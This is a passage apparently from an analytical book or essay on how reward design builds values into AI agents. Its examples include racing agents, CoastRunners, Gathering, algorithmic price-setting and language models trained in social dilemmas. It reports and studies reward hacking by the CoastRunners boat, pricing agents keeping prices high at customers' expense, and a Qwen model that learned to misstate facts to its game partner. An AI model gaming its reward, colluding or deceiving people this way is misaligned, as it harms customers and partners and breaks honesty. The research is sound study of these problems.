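An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why one penalty was not enough. Suppose progress earns 1 point per metre and contact costs c points per second. A pass that gains 30 metres but involves half a second of contact changes the agent's reward by

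30 − 0.5c,

which is positive whenever c is below 60. If only one attempt in five leads to contact, the expected cost falls to 0.1c, and the pass pays whenever c is below 300. The weight is therefore a price on other drivers' safety. Leaving the term out sets that price at zero.

The agent receives the same penalty when a rival causes the contact. Suppose a rival tries to squeeze past. If the agent gives way, it loses 10 metres. If it holds its line, it has a 50% risk of half a second of contact, for an expected penalty of 0.25c. The agent therefore gives way whenever c is above 40. With c at 50, it would bump its way past other cars and also yield to any rival that threatened to bump it.

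Two penalties can solve this problem. If the agent loses 20 points per second for any contact and another 50 for contact it causes, the rough pass leaves it 5 points worse off. Holding the line now has an expected loss of 5 points, half the loss from giving way. If the fault rule misses an offence, the agent still loses 10 points for half a second of contact, so it has no reason to exploit the loophole for a gain of less than 10 metres, though it could for a larger one.

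*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) lists the weights for a later agent with a similar reward. The agent earns 1 point per metre of progress and 3 per metre gained on a nearby car, and loses 6 at each decision when it is touching another car. Gaining 30 metres by overtaking one car therefore earns it 30 + 90 = 120 points, while half a second of contact, or five decisions, loses it only 30.

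A further penalty, equal to half the squared difference in speed, has to make up the other 90 points, or 18 per decision. If speeds are in metres per second, the penalty reaches that level when the cars' speeds differ by 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) throughout the contact. This rough calculation ignores the other terms and the discount on later rewards, but it suggests that a gentle push could increase the agent's total reward and a hard one would not.

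Other developers penalize collisions differently. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns flying vehicles, the penalty is proportional to impact speed rather than to its square. A collision also usually ends the training episode, so the agent loses any reward it could have earned afterwards.

### Races against people

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on three tracks. The human players won by 86 points to 70. The agents committed two collision infractions and received one warning, while the humans committed one infraction.

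The agents could also be too timid. On the final lap, one copy of GT Sophy overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked when he tried to pass it. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes this partly to the cars GT Sophy had practised against, which couldn't catch up once they fell behind, so the agent had little experience of being overtaken.

Before the rematch, the developers trained GT Sophy against stronger, well-behaved opponents and added a test to reject versions that braked under pressure. They also changed its network, training situations and some details of the reward. GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104 points to 52. At Sarthe, it still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to show which team drove more cleanly, but GT Sophy didn't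 need to avoid all contact to win.

Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties more directly by training versions of the October agent without some or all of them. Each version raced in a team of four against four copies of the October agent. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough indication of possible offences. The altered agents were notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

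Changing the practice opponents also affected sportsmanship, even though the reward stayed the same. Agents that trained only against the game's computer drivers caused many collisions when they met GT Sophy. Those that trained against aggressive cars learned to avoid other drivers and became less competitive. The best results came from training against a mixture of the game's drivers and earlier, well-behaved agents. The reward's weights set the penalty for contact, but an agent's experience affects how well it can predict when contact will happen.

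Wurman and colleagues therefore considered ordinary self-play inadequate. A copy of GT Sophy brakes where GT Sophy would, but a person may brake slightly earlier. KataGo loses some games because it trained against a narrow range of opponents, but a similar gap in a racing agent's training can also ruin another driver's race.

The developers made a final judgement when they chose which trained agent to enter. They narrowed down thousands of saved versions using measures of speed and collisions. A committee then studied the results and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. At Sarthe, where eight cars reach the first corners together, the team used one version for the opening 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest of the race.

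### Aggressive and timid drivers

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) changed only the reward weights for overtaking and collisions in Gran Turismo 7, the next game in the series. They compared pairs of recorded races and marked which was more aggressive or more timid. A program then learned weights that matched these judgements, and the researchers trained new agents with those weights.

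| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Result compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near zero | More collisions, no significant improvement in final place |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 | Fewer collisions, worse final place |

The aggressive agents hit other cars more often than the default agents did, without finishing significantly higher. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that spins and trips off the track cancelled out what the agents gained by driving assertively. Six training runs per reward may be too few to detect a small difference in final place. But a developer who compared the agents only by where they finished would not notice the extra collisions.

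The timid agents were safer to race against but less successful. They might suit someone who wants a relaxed race but not someone who wants a serious opponent, and the rules of racing don't determine which player the developer should try to please.

### A language model writes the reward

Developers can also ask a language model to write the reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write one for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". GPT-4o wrote the reward as code and chose its weights.

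In each of four rounds, the system generated ten reward functions and used earlier comparisons to select five for training. GPT-4.1 then examined driving data and video from each pair of trained agents and chose the better one. One of the researchers described the winning agent's faults, and GPT-4o used this feedback to revise the reward.

All 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues analysed discouraged collisions in some way, but only 59% specifically rewarded clean overtaking. They found that most of the functions would score driving in nearly the same way if their weights were adjusted. The model was therefore more reliable at listing suitable considerations than at weighting them. Adjusting the weights did not always fix an agent, though. In one case, the agent finished higher but caused more collisions.

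To set a standard of sportsmanship for testing the final agents, the researchers trained GT Sophy five times and recorded the longest time any of the five agents spent touching other cars and the longest any spent off the track. If a new agent exceeded either limit, it counted as finishing last.

By this standard, all ten agents trained with the full method qualified, and three finished better on average than GT Sophy. When a language model replaced the human feedback, only three of ten qualified, although one also beat GT Sophy. Both versions used the same task description, so asking for good sportsmanship was not enough to produce it reliably.

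Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours GT Sophy, which passes by definition. The test also makes GT Sophy's conduct the standard for other agents. Its limits do not account for who caused the contact or how hard the cars hit each other. An agent just below the limits receives full credit, while a slightly rougher one finishes last.

Lee and colleagues had used a similar procedure with a human standard. Their agent drives using camera images and sensors on the car, without the exact positions of other cars that GT Sophy receives. From each of three training runs, they considered only versions that spent less time in contact than the champion Mikail Hizal did in his worst race, and chose the one that won by the largest margin. The agent outperformed Hizal on two tracks. At Sarthe, it beat most of his results but spent more time in contact than he did overall. Ma and colleagues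 then used the worst figures from five runs of a program as the standard, instead of a champion's worst race.

People don't fully agree on what good racing looks like. Ma and colleagues asked ten people familiar with the game to compare pairs of agents using the same description of the task. The raters agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them almost as often, 74.1% of the time. Because the raters disagreed among themselves, no single reward could match every rater's judgement.

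### Sportsmanship as a constraint

A penalty in the reward still lets an agent commit a foul whenever the gain is large enough. Developers can instead forbid an action or treat it as a rule violation, whatever the agent would gain. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) formalises two racing rules for a pair of simulated cars, a defender in front and an attacker behind. Both rules apply only to the defender.

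The defender blocks the attacker when it is ahead and the sideways distance between the cars' centres is at most one car's width, w. If x and y are the cars' sideways positions, this means

|x − y| ≤ w.

The one-motion rule prevents repeated swerving. A defender breaks it by starting to block, stopping and then blocking again. The enough-space rule forbids a defender from moving into the path of a faster attacker that is trying to pass close to the edge of the track.

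These rules cover conduct that a collision penalty can miss, because a driver who brakes hard to avoid a swerving car may never touch it. Huang and colleagues' planning program works through possible sideways moves by both cars and evaluates each outcome by who is leading and whether anyone has broken a rule.

Developers who write the rules as constraints still have to decide how to assign blame. The definition of blocking uses only the cars' relative positions. If the defender drives straight while the attacker moves out, back in, out and in again, the defender has broken the rule as written. A human steward would presumably see that the attacker caused the violation. Developers could add a condition that the defender must have moved, but then they would have to decide how much movement counts.

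### CoastRunners: using the game's own score

Using a score that somebody else has already written avoids these decisions, but it is not necessarily safer. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an attempt to do this with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players generally try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect success in the race.

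The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a form of reward shaping and explains that such rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based. Ignoring discounts for later rewards, a potential-based reward has the form

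Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is a score for the agent's situation before (s) and after (s′) an action. If an agent returns to its starting situation, its gains and losses cancel out. GT Sophy's progress term works in this way, because a car driving in a small circle loses as many metres as it gains. The CoastRunners boat could come back to the same place with more points each time.

The game's makers could rely on people wanting to finish the race, so their score did not have to reward finishing. OpenAI trained an agent whose only goal was that score. Using a ready-made measure is therefore also a design choice, and developers who use one are responsible for checking what it leaves out. The result here was, as OpenAI put it, "harmless and amusing".

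### Are these norms just part of the task?

One could argue that GT Sophy's sportsmanship has nothing to do with values, just as a chess program's legal moves don't show a moral preference. Racing rules forbid dangerous contact, and drivers who break them lose time, so clean driving may just be part of racing well.

This is partly right. Where a racing rule is definite, the developers only have to reproduce it, and an agent that kept getting penalties would be a poor racer. But the rules of racing leave many decisions to stewards, unlike the rules of chess, which determine whether each move is legal. Wurman and colleagues therefore had no complete rule about blame to copy into the reward.

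Including the stewards' penalties in training wouldn't have fully solved the problem either. In Gran Turismo, a penalised car has to slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. An agent trained only to win would still bump a rival if it expected to gain more from the collision than it would lose from the penalty. Good sportsmanship normally requires a driver to avoid deliberate collisions even when they would improve the driver's result.

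The developers also asked for more than the rules require. Wurman told Digital Trends that GT Sophy used to put two tyres on the grass, which was legal in the game. Polyphony wanted the agent to set a good example of racing style, so Sony changed it to stay within the lines more. The agent then drove a little more cleanly and was still very fast.

Even if all of this counts as part of the task, somebody had to define that part, and other competent developers could have defined it differently. The choice affects rivals more directly than Wu's decision to reward KataGo for winning by more points. An agent's level of aggression can therefore be a value-laden bias in the sense used here, although the harm in a video game is usually no worse than a spoiled race. A very courteous agent isn't neutral either, because it favours opponents over teammates who want to win.

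The stakes would be much higher if someone used similar reward weights to train a controller for a real car. OpenAI warned in 2016 that an agent trained on many racing games, where the penalty for leaving the road is small, might wrongly generalize this to other settings. A penalty for contact that makes for exciting races could be far too small for a public road.

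## Gathering and price-setting: what self-interested rewards teach

GT Sophy's reward included penalties for hitting other cars. Many agents' rewards include no penalty for harming others, so such harm affects what the agents learn only if it changes their own payoff. Two well-known experiments trained simple agents with rewards of this kind and no human data. The agents learned to attack each other in one experiment and to keep prices high at their customers' expense in the other.

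### Apples and a beam

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in Gathering, a simple video game. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to attack is to collect apples without competition.

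Each agent learned only from its own points and treated the other as part of its surroundings. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both agents were in play. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the opponent for longer. DeepMind (2017) adds in a summary of the research that agents with larger networks attacked more at every level of scarcity.

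An example with invented numbers shows why scarcity matters. Suppose two agents each collect one apple every 20 steps. If one spends five steps aiming and firing at the other, it misses a quarter of an apple. It then has the apples to itself for 25 steps and collects them twice as fast, which gains it one and a quarter. But if apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the agent gains nothing by removing its opponent and loses the time it spent aiming.

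The result also depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Designers choose a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives n steps later counts for δⁿ times its full value. In the example, attacking increases the agent's total discounted reward only if δ is above about 0.87, because the losses come before the gains. Leibo and colleagues likewise found that agents with a higher discount factor attacked more, unless apples were very abundant.

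The study compared Gathering with Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf catches the prey, every wolf nearby earns a reward, which is larger if both are there.

| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| More stored experience to learn from | Fewer | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

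Leibo and colleagues attribute the last row to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving opponent takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. A larger network therefore made agents more aggressive in the apple-picking game and more cooperative in the hunting game.

The researchers also matched peaceful agents with aggressive ones. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent scored more by attacking no matter what the other did, but two aggressive agents scored less than two peaceful ones. An agent rewarded only for its own apples has no reason to avoid that joint loss.

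### Did the designers simply build it in?

Loukides (2017) argues in *Artificial intelligence* that we learn "nothing at all" from the Gathering experiment. On this view, agents will shoot if a game allows it and shooting helps them win, and we shouldn't expect them to develop a conscience that nobody programmed. Loukides concludes that people who don't want agents to shoot should not give them the means to do so.

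Loukides is right that the agents' behaviour is no evidence of malice. The designers supplied the beam and made removing an opponent advantageous. But the beam was the same in every version, while the amount of shooting varied with the supply of apples, the size of the network and the discount factor. The experiment therefore identifies settings that developers should check. For example, a developer might enlarge a network to improve its performance without realising that this could also make the agent more aggressive.

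No person lost anything in these games, so the aggression was not yet a value-laden bias. Loukides's remedy would have worked, since agents can collect apples without a beam. It is harder to apply to a pricing program, which must be able to raise prices to do its job.

### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both set a price at the same time, and the share of potential customers who buy from firm i is

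qᵢ = exp[(2 − pᵢ)/0.25] / (1 + exp[(2 − p₁)/0.25] + exp[(2 − p₂)/0.25]).

The 1 in the denominator represents people who buy neither product. A firm that cuts its price gains customers from both its rival and this group. Firm i's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. If the firms met only once, each would charge about 1.47, the equilibrium price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92.

The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For every situation s and price p, it kept an estimate, Q(s, p), of the discounted profit to expect. After each period, it updated the estimate for the price it had just tried:

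Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [profit + δ · max Q(s′, p′)].

The new estimate mixes the old one with the sum of the profit just earned and the best value available in the next situation, s′, discounted by δ. In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. A session ended once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

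The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 if the firms do as well as a monopolist. Over 1,000 sessions, Δ averaged 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration. With three firms it was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

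To find out why neither program cuts its price, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair had settled and then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival lowered its own price in the next period. If both firms had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price earned less profit than if it had left the price alone. Calvano and colleagues interpret the drop and recovery in prices as punishment followed by forgiveness.

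### When undercutting doesn't pay

Simpler numbers show how the threat of punishment can support high prices. Suppose a firm earns 1 per period when both compete and 2 when both keep prices high. If it undercuts a rival that has kept its price high, it earns 3 once, and then 1 in every later period because the rival never cooperates again. Keeping prices high is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ),

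and undercutting is worth

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping prices high is at least as good as undercutting when δ is at least 0.5, because multiplying both values by 1 − δ reduces the comparison to 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ. At δ = 0.9, keeping prices high is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 12. At δ = 0.3, keeping prices high is worth about 2.9 and undercutting about 3.4, so the firm should undercut.

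A rival deters undercutting less if it punishes for only two periods and then returns to the high price. Undercutting then gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each of the next two periods, so high prices hold only if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires δ to be about 0.62 or more.

The program's designer chooses the discount factor, δ, perhaps thinking of it only as a technical setting. A higher δ makes an agent plan further ahead, and it can also make the agent's customers pay more. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain from 85% to 16%. Much of the remaining gain could be due to rounding, because the competitive price was not among the 15 available.

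A high discount factor makes high prices possible but doesn't guarantee them, because competing in every period is also an equilibrium. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that in a simpler game, Q-learning can lead two agents to a cooperative strategy even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

### Collusion or a failure to learn?

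Economists disagree about whether to call these results collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) contrasts two views. Joseph Harrington counts pricing as collusion only if a scheme rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes them for price cuts. Abada and colleagues reply that high prices harm consumers, whatever strategy or learning method produced them.

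The stricter definition matters because programs can also charge high prices by mistake. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among programs with no memory of past prices. Such programs can't respond to a price cut, so the threat of punishment can't explain the high prices, which arose because the programs hadn't learned that undercutting would be profitable.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that this failure came from the way those programs explored. The programs' estimates all started far too high, so each time a program tried a price, its estimate for that price fell and it moved on to another. When Calvano and colleagues used random exploration instead, programs without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, in a market where the product cost 1 and a monopolist would charge 2. Programs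 with memory and a high discount factor still earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, raise a stronger objection. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market and reproduced the high prices and the response to a price cut. They then switched learning off and tested the trained programs in other ways.

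When the researchers forced one program to raise its price, its rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. In 914 pairs, the two programs eventually returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. A return to high prices therefore doesn't show that a program detected and punished a cut. The researchers also paired each program with an opponent that kept its price high until the program undercut it, and then competed forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut this opponent.

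Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible response to each program's rival. Undercutting for one period lost money in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the original study. But the best long-term plan increased a program's profit by an average of 17.5%. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations.

The original researchers have answered some of this. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues pointed out that after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further. There is no obvious reason why a system merely drifting back to its resting point would do so. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues argued that punishing price rises is compatible with genuine collusion, although they found it puzzling. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also describes more modern programs whose behaviour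 fits the logic of reward and punishment.

The 2020 study reports that in about half of its sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other in the situations they actually reached, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one of their 1,024 pairs. They think the earlier test checked only single price changes, not long-term plans. Their training also differed, but when they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%. Running both tests on the same large set of programs would resolve the discrepancy.

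Both sides agree that the cooperation depends on the particular pair of programs. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% when they gave trained programs new partners. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study, a similar measure based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 when learning was off. The cooperation resembles the private conventions of Hanabi agents, which lose the players points when they fail, except that its failure lowers the prices customers pay.

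### Slow learning and chosen settings

Another objection is that such programs learn too slowly for companies to use. With mid-range settings, the 2020 programs needed an average of 850,000 periods, or several years if each period lasts a few minutes. Calvano and colleagues note that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. The programs would then face unfamiliar competitors, but when trained programs were paired with new opponents and kept learning, they recovered most of their profits in less than a tenth of the original training time.

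The number of available prices also matters. With the same amount of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's price measure fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues found a smaller effect, with Δ still at 70% when 100 prices were available.

The method of updating can make an even bigger difference. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites experiments in which programs came close to monopoly prices when they learned only from the prices they tried, but priced competitively when they also estimated what other prices would have earned. The paper's own analysis shows that high prices can last forever without punishment, so a regulator who looks only for punishment could miss them.

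These results make it unlikely that every pair of pricing programs will charge high prices. The problem could still be real, since a company could choose settings that produce it. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. Regulators could try to weaken the threats if those support the high prices, but having the programs explore more might be enough if they have never tried a profitable price cut.

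### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but there was no public record of which ones used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing behaviour.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. They found that profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely helped stations understand their customers better, stations without competitors would probably have benefited too.

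In an earlier working paper, Assad puts the increase at 9% for stations with competitors. In local markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. This fits the idea that the programs' interaction raises prices. But the researchers could not see the software's code or its objective, and as Calvano and colleagues noted in 2023, such field studies usually can't identify the mechanism.

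### Language models as price-setters

Language models need no training in a particular market, so the objection about slow learning does not apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like the one in the 2020 study. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention cooperation.

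Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Over 21 runs of 300 periods with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

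Agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers restarted a run from an earlier point, with an agent's notes replaced by a warning about price wars. Prices rose substantially. Unlike the Q-learning programs, these agents had learned from human text before they entered the market, and nobody knows which part of that training led them to try to avoid price wars.

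*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first wording and 29% with the second. The effect therefore depends on the model as well as the wording. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found another form of cooperation, in which agents divided the market between them in a game where firms choose how much of several products to sell.

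So a sentence in the instructions can change what customers pay even when the stated goal stays the same. The person who writes it may not intend to raise prices, and customers will probably never see it.

### What the law can reach

In the United States, unlawful collusion generally requires an agreement. *Learning to Charge More* explains that it is therefore generally legal for programs to reach high prices without communicating, and that the algorithmic pricing cases brought so far fit the traditional model of an agreement.

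Lawsuits filed in 2026 follow the same pattern. In June, consumers accused Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven and other petrol retailers in California of giving confidential data and control over prices to a software company, Kalibrate, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*. TechSpot's *Gas stations accused of using AI to inflate fuel prices* (2026) reports that the proposed class action relies on the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust law. Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* reports that in November two ticket buyers accused major airlines of sharing pricing information through a common data hub.

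Both lawsuits allege that companies shared data through an intermediary, whereas the programs in Calvano and colleagues' market shared only their public prices. Even if both succeed, they may not establish that it is illegal for independent programs to learn to charge more.

Officials expect companies to understand their software. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Companies can also test a program before using it. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could test the program too, in a simulation of the industry under investigation, which they could not do with human managers.

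### Who pays for the missing term

The market model makes it possible to calculate the cost to customers. Economists measure customers' benefit as the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. If both firms charge p, the average benefit per potential customer in this model is

0.25 · log(1 + 2 · exp[(2 − p)/0.25]).

Together, 100 potential customers gain about 71.5 at the competitive price and 44.0 at 1.78, a price the programs often settled on. At the higher price, customers lose 27.5 per period, while the two firms together gain only 20. Nobody gains the remaining 7.5, because about 11 people who would have bought at the competitive price no longer do.

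The programs' reward does not include this loss. If a designer subtracted the loss, weighted above about 0.73, from the firms' combined profit, the competitive price would score higher than a price of 1.78. Leaving the loss out is a judgement about whose interests count, even if such values belong to the designers and not to the software.

High prices meet the condition that the agent's behaviour affects somebody's interests. It is less clear whether the task requires them. Identical programs with the same reward settle on different prices in different runs, so the task doesn't dictate an exact price. But a program that prices competitively may earn its owner less, and one could argue that any competent profit-maximiser will look for higher prices. To the extent that this is true, the bias comes from making profit the only objective, not from an accident of training. Companies that select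 programs by profit will then tend to choose those that charge customers more. In Gran Turismo, by contrast, the more aggressive agents finished no higher, so developers could make them safer without worsening their results.

Firms have little reason to count their customers' losses in an agent's reward, but regulators can make high prices less profitable. Garra tested three interventions. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but some stayed above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding another active seller had the strongest effect. The damages were designed to grow with the overcharge, unlike a fixed fine. In a real market, they would deter a firm only if an authority could detect the overcharge and the law allowed a penalty for it.

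## Language models trained to win games and contests

The Q-learning programs that kept prices high started with no learned behaviour, so what they did came from the reward, the settings and chance. A language model has already learned from a large amount of human writing, and its developers have usually trained it to be helpful and honest. Before anyone trains it to win a game, it tends to cooperate, keep to the facts and refuse some requests.

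Training on a narrow reward can gradually remove these tendencies. It can also change how the model behaves outside the game, because the same network also answers questions, writes code and gives advice. Tendencies from pretraining can survive if the reward doesn't depend on them, as they did in Christian and colleagues' reward models, but many contests reward a model for abandoning what it learned earlier.

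### Cooperative habits under a selfish reward

Small networks trained from scratch tend to learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether human norms would keep language models from doing the same. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to earn points for themselves in three games, with each model playing against a copy of itself.

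In the researchers' version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The researchers called the actions A and B and never named the game, because it had probably appeared in the models' training text. Every model started out earning more than two players who always defect would, then shifted towards defection. Models from every family also ended up playing greedily in the other two games.

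In Trust-and-Split, one of those games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If both claim all ten, they get five each. Their combined score is highest when they reveal their hands truthfully and give every coin to the player with the winning hand.

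Suppose a sharing agent claims all ten coins when it has the winning hand and none when it doesn't, while a greedy agent always claims all of them. If each player has the winning hand half the time, the agent's average points per round are as follows.

| | Partner shares | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 50 | 25 |
| Agent is greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

An agent that switches from sharing to greed gains 2.5 points whatever its partner does, and the partner loses 25. The agent's reward doesn't include the partner's loss. The trained models told each other their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

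Some models had no cooperative habit to begin with. In Trust-and-Split, the Llama and Gemma models played badly at first and then became greedy, while the Qwen models did better for a while before they became greedy too. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore better evidence that training removed a cooperative habit.

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began earning more at GPT-5 nano's expense, sometimes by misstating whose hand was higher. The researchers could afford only one run, so it is unclear how often this training would teach a model to lie.

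### Accounting for the partner's response

An obvious remedy is to reward each agent for the two players' combined score. Agents trained this way earned the maximum with each other, but greedy agents took advantage of them (the 25-point cell in the table).

Piche and colleagues had more success with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, although a partner who is also learning will respond to how the agent treats it. Training normally strengthens an action according to its advantage, A₁, or how much better than expected it turned out. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ in round t with

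A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k),

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the weight of the added term. The sum is positive if earlier rounds went well for the agent and negative if they went badly. Training therefore strengthens actions that help the partner after good treatment and actions that hurt it after bad treatment.

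For example, suppose sharing has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and βγ is 1. If the sum over earlier rounds is 2, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training makes sharing more likely. If the sum is −2, the total is −7, so training makes sharing less likely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last action. This gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.9 and no fixed last round, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points, while always defecting earns 5 + 9 = 14. Against someone who always cooperates, always defecting would earn 50.

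Six of eight training runs reached the highest joint reward in Trust-and-Split, and new selfish agents learned to cooperate when trained against these six. The other two runs fell short, so a developer who trained only once could still end up with a worse partner. In the third game, dividing several kinds of items, the agents achieved about 86% of the benefit of full cooperation. But a single defection could end their cooperation permanently, so a person who made one careless offer might find it hard to repair the damage.

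An agent can therefore play these games well without being greedy. Developers who train an agent only on its own payoff are choosing a design that leaves its partners worse off. If those partners are people, the resulting greed is a value-laden bias.

### Selfishness outside the game

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans found that a language model trained to play a game greedily may also become less generous elsewhere. They trained a model to maximise its payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave it three tests that were not part of its training.

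The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the same model before training. The tests included the dictator game, in which a player divides a sum with someone who has no say in the split. Another test, of social value orientation, measured how much weight a player gives to another person's payoff. The last test was a questionnaire about narcissism, covering self-admiration and rivalry.

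The first two tests resemble the training game because they also involve sharing payoffs with somebody else. The questionnaire is less like the game, but a model's answers about itself are weak evidence of how it would act. The result is therefore good evidence that selfishness spreads to other decisions about how to divide things, and weaker evidence of a general change in character.

The choice of opponent probably mattered as much as the choice of game. An agent whose partner keeps cooperating learns that betrayal scores higher. A tit-for-tat player would have made cooperation the better strategy, so the model could have learned a different habit from the same payoffs.

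### Winning over an audience

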